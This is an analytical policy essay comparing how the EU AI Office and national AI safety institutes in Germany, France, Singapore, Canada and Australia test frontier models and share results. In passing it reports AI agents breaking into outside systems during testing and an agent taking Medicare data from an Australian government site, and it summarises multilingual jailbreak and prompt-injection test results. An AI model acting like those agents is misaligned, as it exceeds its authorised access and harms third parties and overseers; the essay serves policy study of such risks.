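The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

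The harder cases concern two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents, and an Anthropic model's gaining access to three outside organisations during testing. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed that the Commission was looking into both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. A legal power is most useful in such cases, because a body like AISI would have had to accept the first set of documents or hope for better ones.

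On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests inside the companies, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round this by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Office could be powerless while a developer is still testing a model, even if the model is already attacking other people's computers. AISI does much of its most useful work during that testing stage.

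Four months of requests is not slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. But AI models change faster than social networks. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale between the October requests and the reports of a formal investigation.

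One way to keep up would be to have evaluators work inside the companies all the time. The Office will hold an online workshop on this approach, called "embedded evaluation", in January 2027. Embedded evaluators are independent but get much the same access as employees to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what qualifications they would need, whether they should see training data and incident records, and on what grounds a developer could delay or censor their reports. Those grounds are important for states without an institute, which may only ever see the published version.

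Hungary has gone further and proposed that the EU put its own safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026). The July regulation already allows employee-level access, but only for an evaluation with a set purpose, so a permanent team would probably need the developer's consent or a new law. Placing three people in each of five laboratories would also take up more than a third of the AI safety unit's staff. The Office could use independent evaluators instead of its own employees, but they would come from the same small pool as its contractors.

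Martino Lena argues that access is not enough, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. For example, when OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is the cautious choice, but a developer that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for an equally dangerous model. Lena wants the Office to keep a public list of the decisions left to developers and to have each developer record what it chose. This wouldn't replace testing, but it would take few staff to run, and officials in a country with no institute could use it to compare developers' safety reports.

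## Germany and France: national institutes inside a shared system

The AI Office already evaluates models on behalf of Germany and France, yet both have set up their own institutes. Either they are paying twice for the same work, or they need something a shared institute in Brussels doesn't give them.

Germany signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but took two more years to found an institute. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) complained that Germany and Italy were being left out of the international network of institutes. The EU had a seat in that network, so they evidently didn't think a shared seat was enough.

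Anthropic's Mythos model made the question urgent. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) traces the wider public interest to a debate about whether attackers could use the model against Germany's financial system. The German government initially had no access to Mythos, and the AI Office could not yet compel a developer to provide access.

### From the decision to the launch

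On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, approved the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). According to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026), Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said the next day that the institute would follow the British model, test new AI models quickly and advise the government.

The government started with a "virtual" institute, in which two existing agencies do the work, instead of waiting for staff and a building. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, handles security. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, or BNetzA), best known for regulating electricity and telephone networks, covers safety more broadly. invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) adds that the two agencies are looking at leading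 models together, mainly for cyber risks and increasingly for loss of control.

This nucleus was working by early August, and the formal launch followed in Berlin on 31 August. There was no photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

The BSI brought some experience with it. Kühn's *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (2025) described the agency's Saarbrücken office, which had about 30 staff and two AI units, one working on the security of AI and the other on assessment methods and consumer protection. That is a useful start, though AISI has more than three times as many technical staff. It is unclear how many people now work for DE-AISI. famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the launch announcement gave neither a budget nor a number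 of posts, and that the two ministries in charge had not answered a question about them.

The government plans a second phase with more capacity and a wider remit, but it has not said what the limits of that remit will be. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the remit has already grown. The council's decision in June seems to have dealt mainly with cybersecurity. By the launch, the government also wanted the institute to assess the opportunities that advanced models offer Germany and to share security findings with companies and civil society.

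Outside the government, two camps disagree about how wide the institute's remit should be. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, favours limiting it to offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as healthcare and policing.

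The narrow version looks better for the first few years. An institute starting with a few dozen borrowed staff can't be good at everything, and national authorities already supervise most AI used in hospitals or offices. Pralle and colleagues give another reason to settle the matter soon. A developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know whether it is dealing with scientists or a possible future regulator.

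Saarland, Bavaria and supporters of several other cities also competed to host the institute, and Saarland's premier offered to cover the rent for a time. Berlin won the first phase because it is close to the ministries, but the site for the second phase is still open. A government may therefore want a national institute partly for the jobs and prestige it brings to a region, a motive unrelated to how well the AI Office is doing its work.

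### The case for a state-owned company

DE-AISI does not yet have a permanent legal form. Pralle and colleagues suggest a GmbH (a limited liability company) owned solely by the federal government, and Bitkom wants the same.

The main reason is pay. A German rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* forbids bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. A company would still be subject to this rule, but parliament could exempt it by law, and it would not be bound by public-sector pay agreements in the way an authority is.

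Parliament has already done something similar for SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which is a state-owned GmbH that funds risky projects. A 2023 law lets SPRIND pay someone more if it has compelling reasons, without asking a ministry for permission during salary negotiations.

The same law lets SPRIND manage 30% of its yearly federal funding itself, including carrying money into the next year and moving it between approved purposes. If DE-AISI had €60 million a year and the same rule, it could hold back up to €18 million for tests nobody foresaw when parliament passed the budget.

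Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that all these advantages come from the special law, and they leave open whether a public authority could obtain them too. The British experience suggests that it could, since AISI hires quickly and pays well from inside a government department. Still, a company is probably the easier route in Germany, because lawmakers could copy much of the SPRIND law.

A company would still be open to political influence, however, because the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. This would keep the institute accountable to elected politicians but also let a minister steer the research. Wählisch points to the American institute, whose mission changed with the administration, and calls for stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The German law would have to guarantee both explicitly.

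Proposed budgets range from €60 million a year to at least €75 million, roughly AISI's budget. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that. It proposes releasing the money in stages as the institute hires first-rate people, starting with a technical head who has an international reputation. This condition is sensible, given the AI Office's trouble filling its posts.

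At the end of October, the German government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

### Does DE-AISI complement the AI Office?

The German government says DE-AISI will complement the EU's system rather than duplicate it. This claim is more convincing for some of the institute's tasks than for others.

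The argument is most convincing for advice to the national government. The AI Office follows the Commission's priorities, whereas DE-AISI works for German ministers. Bitkom wants it to write regular assessments for the Chancellery, the National Security Council and the ministries responsible for digital affairs, the interior and defence. If a new model appeared, the interior minister could ask DE-AISI the next day what it meant for Germany, and the institute would have to answer.

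A small team without a laboratory could often give the minister this kind of advice from AISI's published reports. But as Pralle and colleagues note, Germany would then depend on what foreign institutes were willing to share. A team that runs some tests itself is also better able to notice when someone else's result looks wrong. Wählisch suggests that DE-AISI could help German authorities challenge assessments by AI companies and foreign institutes, which would be a good use of a modest staff.

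Security assessments are the second clear gap, because national security stays with the member states. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market and by harm that can spread widely, so the Office has little reason to study how exposed any one country is. For example, if a model were unusually good at attacking a type of control system found mainly in German waterworks, Germany might face an emergency that the Office considered minor.

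To judge such a danger, the institute would need to know where German systems are weak, and some of that information is secret. The present arrangement helps because the BSI is a security agency, an advantage that a separate company might lose. Bitkom says the company would need a new law to gain access to classified material, and expects this only in the medium term. A company could therefore hire outside experts more easily, but at least at first it would have more difficulty showing them the most important documents.

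The two bodies overlap most in testing frontier models. The four dangers on Bitkom's list nearly match four of the five risks for which the AI Office is already buying tests. Both bodies would test the same models and need the same scarce specialists. DE-AISI has to ask developers for access to their models, which the AI Office can compel them to give.

Wählisch warns that without a clear division of labour, Germany risks overlapping research, competing assessments and confusion about who must respond to a threat. Even supporters of a German institute share part of this worry. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind an early plan for such an institute, cautions against building another centre that adds to the fragmentation.

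The government replies that DE-AISI does science and gives advice, while the AI Office enforces the law. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since two bodies with different purposes can still run the same test. A better reply is that DE-AISI can run tests that the Office can't easily run. It doesn't need a legal ground or a consultation with 27 governments before it examines a model that anyone can download. It could also look beyond general-purpose models. Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, which are trained on genetic sequences and might help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose under the AI Act.

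Some repetition is also useful. If DE-AISI and the Office tested the same model separately and got different answers, they would have found a mistake or learnt that the result depends on the method. But this only helps if they compare results, and it does not justify repeating every test. The German agencies were already exchanging technical information with the AI Office, France and Britain by the launch. DE-AISI would probably add most by checking a few important results and spending the rest of its time on models and questions that the Office does not cover.

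Formally, there is no overlap in enforcement, because DE-AISI cannot fine a company or stop it from selling a model. In practice the separation is less clear, because the institute's two parent agencies are regulators. The BSI has enforcement powers in information security. BNetzA has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany, and the federal states may also delegate their supervision of AI systems to it, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026).

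A developer could therefore worry about what happens to anything it tells DE-AISI in confidence. BNetzA might learn of a weakness in a general-purpose model through the institute and then ask the Commission to use its powers over that model, which BNetzA can do when its own supervision requires it. Pralle and colleagues suggest that DE-AISI should perhaps share only general findings with the two agencies and withhold confidential information about particular developers.

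Wählisch has the opposite worry, that the institute could do impressive research that changes nothing, so he wants a formal route from its findings to an authority that can act on them. It is hard to satisfy both demands. Developers will volunteer less if findings lead more reliably to enforcement, and regulators will find the results less useful if the institute does more to protect developers' secrets.

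One compromise would be for DE-AISI to keep ordinary weaknesses confidential while the developer repaired them, but report any immediate danger to life or critical infrastructure to the AI Office. Developers would at least know these terms before they handed over a model. Some would probably still refuse, and Germany would then have to rely on the Office's legal powers. A regulator and a separate scientific institute can help each other in this way only if they agree on what information to share.

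### France's lighter arrangement

France set up its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in January 2025, more than a year before Germany acted. INESIA is closer to a standing agreement between agencies than to a new organisation. Wählisch explains that it brings together four existing bodies and has no separate legal identity.

The four bodies have different skills. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency. Inria is a large public research institute for computer science. LNE, the national metrology laboratory, tests products and measuring instruments, and has applied the same approach to AI. PEReN is a small team of data scientists who help French regulators examine digital platforms. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for businesses.

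The French government gave INESIA three tasks at its launch: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the regulation of AI, and evaluating how well and how reliably models perform. The second task clearly distinguishes it from the German institute, whose government has kept regulation out of its remit. French testers may find it easier to get findings to a regulator, but developers have more reason to be careful about what they share with them.

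INESIA is not a legal entity, so it has essentially only the resources its members choose to contribute. The members keep their own employees, laboratories and budgets. France could therefore start quickly, without a new law or a contest between cities, but INESIA can't offer a researcher a job in its own name or outbid a company for one. Each member also has other work, and a director of ANSSI dealing with a serious cyber attack may not want to lend anyone to a study of AI agents.

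Its published work so far includes tests done with other countries. In 2025, for example, French testers took part in the network's joint exercise on AI agents, and the participants published the results together. This is a reasonable way to contribute for a country with good laboratories but no wish to build another AISI. It is less suited to testing every new leading model within days, which takes a permanent team with few other duties.

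DE-AISI's first phase looks much like INESIA, with two agencies instead of four. Germany plans to expand it into a larger institute, but until it funds that institute and settles its legal form, the two countries' arrangements differ little in practice. The French model would be easier for a smaller state to copy. Such a state may have no equivalent of Inria or LNE, but it could ask its cybersecurity agency and a good university group to work together under someone in the prime minister's office.

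### Why the AI Office was not enough

Both governments wanted staff who could answer questions from their own ministers, study dangers to their own country, and represent it in dealings with foreign institutes. The AI Office was never designed to do this for each of 27 governments, and giving it more testers would not change that.

Governments would have less need for national institutes if the shared body had different rules. The Office could, for instance, routinely brief governments on its results and reserve some staff to answer their questions. A new shared institute could write both duties into its founding agreement, which would give its members less reason to build laboratories at home.

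The security work is harder to share. A government will hesitate to tell 26 others, even close allies, which of its power stations are easiest to attack, so someone at home has to combine the shared test results with the secret information. For most small states, that probably means a few people inside an existing security agency. Germany's plans go well beyond this, and the case for spending €60 million or more a year rests largely on frontier testing, which is the task where Germany least needs a separate institute.

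## Singapore, Canada and Australia: small institutes that specialise

Singapore, Canada and Australia each have a small institute, which they hope to make useful by choosing subjects that the British and Americans are unlikely to cover. They have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office to test models for them, and none has tried to build an institute like Britain's AISI.

The case for specialising depends on which findings apply in every country. If AISI finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended network, that finding applies in Australia too, and Australia would learn little by paying to repeat the test. But a British report may not help a government that wants to know whether a model's safeguards work in Malay, or whether a chatbot gives correct advice on Australian consumer law.

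### Singapore: regional languages and everyday products

In 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute, with a mandate to lead the country's evaluation work. Two public bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), had given the centre S$50 million in 2022. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, while IMDA and the centre share the technical work.

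The university base helped Singapore start quickly. When the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published its comparison *The global AI safety institute network, explained* in 2024, the Digital Trust Centre had already red-teamed a frontier model (tried to make it misbehave), while the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit. A university can also train its own recruits, and the Digital Trust Centre aims to produce 100 specialists. But a campus is poorly suited to secret work on power stations.

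The S$50 million also pays for research on privacy technology and digital identity, so it overstates what Singapore spends on testing AI. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts the Singaporean institute's budget at about A$11 million a year. That is close to the whole grant divided evenly over five years, so the amount spent on AI is probably lower, unless the government has added money since. The official descriptions of the Singaporean, Canadian and Australian institutes give no headcounts.

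Much of the centre's testing concerns languages. It worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and with Canada's to check how consistently grading models mark answers in different languages. A grading model that is bad at Thai, for example, may pass a dangerous answer as harmless, making the model under test look safer than it is.

The centre also studies the everyday use of AI, including whether people become emotionally dependent on it or let it do too much of their thinking. With South Korea's institute, it tested whether AI agents leak private data during routine tasks. An agent can do harm by sending a customer's file to the wrong person even if it isn't especially capable, so a test of a model's maximum ability would miss the problem. The risk comes largely from the data and tools that a company connects to the model. A small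 institute can therefore study it using the version on sale. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists the institute alongside AI Verify, IMDA's testing framework and toolkit for organisations that want to check their own systems.

Singapore's neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) can get some of this expertise without an institute of their own. The centre's workshops and red-teaming challenges teach their officials and researchers how to test a model and show how it fails in their languages. The exchange is sensible because Singapore has the engineers and software, and its neighbours have native speakers who can tell when an answer is insulting or dangerous. But Singapore chooses the programme. A Cambodian minister worried about a new model has no right to order a test from the centre, and the workshops don't include access to unreleased models.

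Singapore doesn't seem to have much early access to share. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with Microsoft to exchange good practice on testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October it signed another with Anthropic, which promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. But Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, reports that Singapore gets no priority access to the company's unreleased models. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic that February. GIC may never have asked for early access, but a poorer country with a good testing record still shouldn't count on getting it. Most tests of languages and everyday products work just as well on a released model, though the public is already using it by then.

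### Canada: a research fund with a small office

Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024 (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*), with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Its mandate is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. The institute is part of the federal innovation department, where a dedicated office handles policy and foreign partners, but most of the research happens elsewhere.

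More than half of the money, C$27 million, goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gives grants to outside researchers. That leaves at most C$23 million for the office and for projects that the government directs, mainly through the National Research Council, a public research organisation. Researchers propose the CIFAR projects, but the government can order the Council to study a question it needs answered.

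In 2025 CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, an average of C$200,000 each (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). The total is less than half of the C$5.4 million a year that CIFAR would have to spend to use up its C$27 million in five years. Ten were short, risky projects on subjects such as misinformation. The other two are longer collaborations, one on fake AI-generated evidence in the justice system and one on AI models that treat speakers of some dialects worse than others. The programme also supported a study by the Vector Institute in Toronto of how reliable and accurate 11 leading models are.

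Another C$1 million goes towards AISI's Alignment Project. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian teams will each receive up to C$165,000 a year through the project. This looks like good value because Canadian researchers join a much larger programme that Britain already runs.

Grants are a good way to use a country's existing expertise, and Canada has plenty. Its programme involves more than 55 experts, far more than C$10 million a year would cover at the salaries AISI pays. But a professor with a two-year grant can't put other work aside immediately when a minister wants to know what a new model can do.

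Canada does some testing itself. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists 13 government-directed projects on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of AI agents and new evaluations. The institute has also contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the network's joint exercises. It has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer, on safety research and testing. Testing Cohere's models could become a useful speciality, since British and American testers have less reason to spend time on them than on OpenAI's.

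When the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute opened, an official told The Logic that the government had not decided which risks to check for or whether to test models before release. The institute still emphasises methods more than results for particular models. In its first blog post, in July 2026, the institute advised evaluators on what to publish about their tests. Other institutes can use such advice, but the Canadian government can't learn from it how dangerous a model is.

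### Australia: a late start and a sudden promotion

Australia signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but did not announce its institute until November 2025. The institute became operational on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* lists three goals: to test new models and applications, to help regulators respond to AI harms, and to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests.

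The government has budgeted A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts the first year's share at only A$3.5 million. AISI spends roughly A$600,000 per employee. At that rate, A$7.9 million a year would support about 13 people, or somewhat more if the institute did not make large research grants as AISI does.

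Kate Conroy, a philosopher who led work on AI for the Royal Australian Air Force, runs the institute. Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech that the assistant technology minister gave in July, said that the team included people from AISI and Google DeepMind and had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He did not name the models or give any results. The minister also described two research projects:

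- With the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, the institute is studying what happens when many AI agents deal with one another. One agent might pass a false or malicious instruction to the next, and no single company would be able to see the whole chain.
- CSIRO, the national science agency, is leading a project on how people can oversee very capable AI systems. The institute and British partners are supporting it.

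Both subjects suit a small institute, because a few good researchers can make progress on them without testing every new model.

Critics mostly said the institute came too late and was too small. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young report in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia* that Ed Husic, a former technology minister from the governing party, complained that the government had let 12 months "waltz right on past us". Senator David Pocock asked why Australia was spending so much less than Britain and Canada. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute would get "stronger and better over time". An opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, proposed spending up to A$100 million a year. That is nearly AISI's budget, so the piece is in effect arguing for a full national institute.

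A better criticism, from an article on the blog hey.paris, is that Australia has no leading developer, so its testers will mostly see models after their worldwide release. The article calls this "less prevention than documentation" and argues that Australia therefore needs a niche. It suggests testing how models handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules.

The Australian government then gave its institute a much bigger job. On 18 June, 16 days after the institute opened, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website and took Medicare statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until September (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that could fine frontier developers. Developers would have to report incidents quickly and let outsiders test their models. The institute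 would do this testing, and the government also accepted a recommendation that the institute work more closely with the country's cyber agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

This would give Australia something closer to the AI Office's powers, in a much smaller market. Australia may have more leverage than its population suggests, because Anthropic reportedly wants to make the country its second home for training models. But the government set the institute's budget when the institute was only going to give advice. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the skilled testers, "Where are those people in the plan?" Thirteen people could not test every frontier model sold in Australia to a standard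 that would withstand a legal challenge from a developer.

### What could they not have read in a British or American report?

Language testing is the clearest case for small institutes specialising, and Singapore has done the most of it. An English-language test can't show whether safeguards fail in Malay or whether the grading model understands Tamil. Canada's tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu are useful for the same reason, and many Canadians speak these languages at home. A large institute could hire translators and run such tests too, but it would have little reason to put those languages first.

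Local law is also a good subject, though the three institutes have produced less on it so far. Canada's project on fake evidence is the best example. British researchers can measure how convincing a fake recording is, but what a Canadian judge should do with one depends on Canadian rules of evidence. Australia's institute is supposed to give technical help to the regulators who enforce laws on privacy, consumer protection and online safety. If one of them asked whether a popular chatbot misleads customers about their refund rights, someone in Australia would have to write the test.

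Local knowledge probably matters most in testing critical infrastructure, the area where the three institutes have published least. None of them mentions a test on its own country's power grid, water supply or hospitals in its official accounts, though such work might be secret. Australia is in the best position to start because the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, is already one of the institute's technical partners. The institute and the directorate could build a copy of a government portal like the one OpenAI's agent entered and see which models can get in. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic covers incident response as well as evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Australia waited about three months for a developer's warning, and prompt warnings might protect a small country better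 than another test would.

A state could also specialise in something that other countries need. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia should learn how to verify an international agreement to slow AI development. For example, inspectors might monitor a data centre's electricity use to tell whether it is training a model. Australia has no frontier developers to protect, so it has less reason to steal rivals' secrets. It also has experience from hosting 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test-ban treaty, and researchers could try out methods in its 160 data centres.

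I find this argument persuasive as a reason for Australia to specialise in verification, but less so as a claim that Australia is neutral. The Lowy Institute itself accepts that China would not see an American ally as neutral, and if Anthropic starts training models in Australia, the country will have a developer to protect. Australia's AI institute also has no mandate for verification yet.

### Do small institutes just buy a seat at meetings?

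A sceptic could say, with some evidence, that these institutes exist mainly so that their governments can attend the network's meetings. Ayres presented Australia's institute as a commitment the country had made in Seoul. Canada's briefing note gives a lot of space to meetings, partnerships and research agendas. According to hey.paris, "a willingness to participate" is not enough to bring to an international network.

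The best reply is that a seat can be worth several million dollars a year if the country has people who can use it. Australia's agreements with Britain and Canada, signed in May 2026, give its institute access to testing methods and to information about risks, some of which the partners presumably don't publish. Officials without technical staff would struggle to use the methods or the information.

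Partners also have more reason to share with an institute that gives them something back. In 2024 some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work, not because it was first. A small institute can't do the best work on every subject, but it might on one. If Singapore stopped testing, other institutes would lose work on regional languages that would be hard to replace. Canada's grants produce useful research, though CIFAR could award most of them without an institute.

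It is too early to judge Australia's results, but its recruitment suggests that it has not really chosen a speciality. According to hey.paris, its first job adverts covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation of information and wider systemic risks. With 13 people, the institute would have two or three for each subject.

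## Joint testing by the international network

The network whose meetings these small institutes attend has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of the Seoul statement, but two signatories, Germany and Italy, were still not members in July 2026. Kenya is a member although it did not sign.

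The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, they wanted to cooperate on research, develop good testing practice, find common ways to interpret results and share information more widely. They also hoped to avoid duplicating one another's work, probably the aim that matters most to a small state.

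In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported that the change reflected a "re-focus" of the group's priorities and that Britain had become its coordinator. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, said in DSIT's announcement (2025) that the network would help its partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The new name is more accurate, since nearly all the network's published testing has studied how to measure models rather than which ones are dangerous.

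The United States gave up the chair but stayed a member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American centre participates partly to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will advocate for American interests in the network. Smaller member states shouldn't assume that all members want the same thing from membership.

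### What the members have agreed to share

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have promised very little. Under the network's *Mission statement*, their work "may include" joint tests and sharing the results of domestic tests, "as appropriate", so each member decides for itself what to share.

What evaluators should share was still an open question for the members in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. That July, Canada's institute proposed that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons or working ways around a model's safeguards. This is sensible advice on what to publish, but it doesn't settle what one government should tell another in confidence, and the members have published no agreement on that.

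The network has announced no common budget. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million at its launch for research on AI-generated content, but each funder kept control of its own money.

### The pilot: one model and three different scores

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Only the Americans ran the third, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

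The first two benchmarks were probably already too easy to distinguish between good models. The testers used them anyway to find out whether three institutes running the same test would get the same score.

The American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model on GSM8K and got scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9% respectively. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Someone who saw only the scores might think that Singapore had tested a weaker model.

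The three teams met every week, exchanged their code and logs, and read through the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they traced the gap to two settings: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and the limit on how much the model could write. Software can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a tight limit can cut a model off before it finishes. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

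The reading test scores differed even though nobody had made a mistake. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving their instructions. The other two teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with a skilled user, while the British score is probably closer to what an ordinary user would get. A law restricting models that scored above 80 would cover this model only if it relied on the American result.

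### Ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the language part of the second exercise, published in February 2025, and Britain led the cybersecurity part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the language part. The testers used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), but the testers used only part of it in some languages.

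Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the set-up affected the results. Together the members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and they also shared the work of reading the answers. Canada took Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, for example, while Kenya took Kiswahili. Sharing the work saves effort, since few institutes could find people who speak Telugu or Kiswahili and also know how to test a model.

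A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not. Human reviewers then checked its marks and overruled those they disagreed with. On average, 85.1% of one tested model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Privacy was a surprising exception, where both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

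The largest gap the Japanese team reported was in prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override the model's instructions by slipping text into a request. These attacks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other 33% and 23% of the time. A government that read only the English results would have thought its citizens much better protected than they were.

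Some differences between languages came from the prompts rather than the model. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy", so a model that helped the Malay speaker had received a more innocent request. Another prompt tested whether a model would help someone violate the copyright on a poem by T. S. Eliot, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

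Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. This would make each test more realistic but the results harder to compare across languages, because the tests would differ somewhat. A state that mainly wants to protect its own citizens should probably accept that tradeoff. A researcher who wants to know whether safeguards are weaker in Korean than in English may prefer the literal version, after checking it for words like *menyalin*.

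### How far to trust an automated judge

Automated judges appeal to a small institute because they can mark thousands of answers overnight. But in six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time, and in Japanese the rate reached 18.9%.

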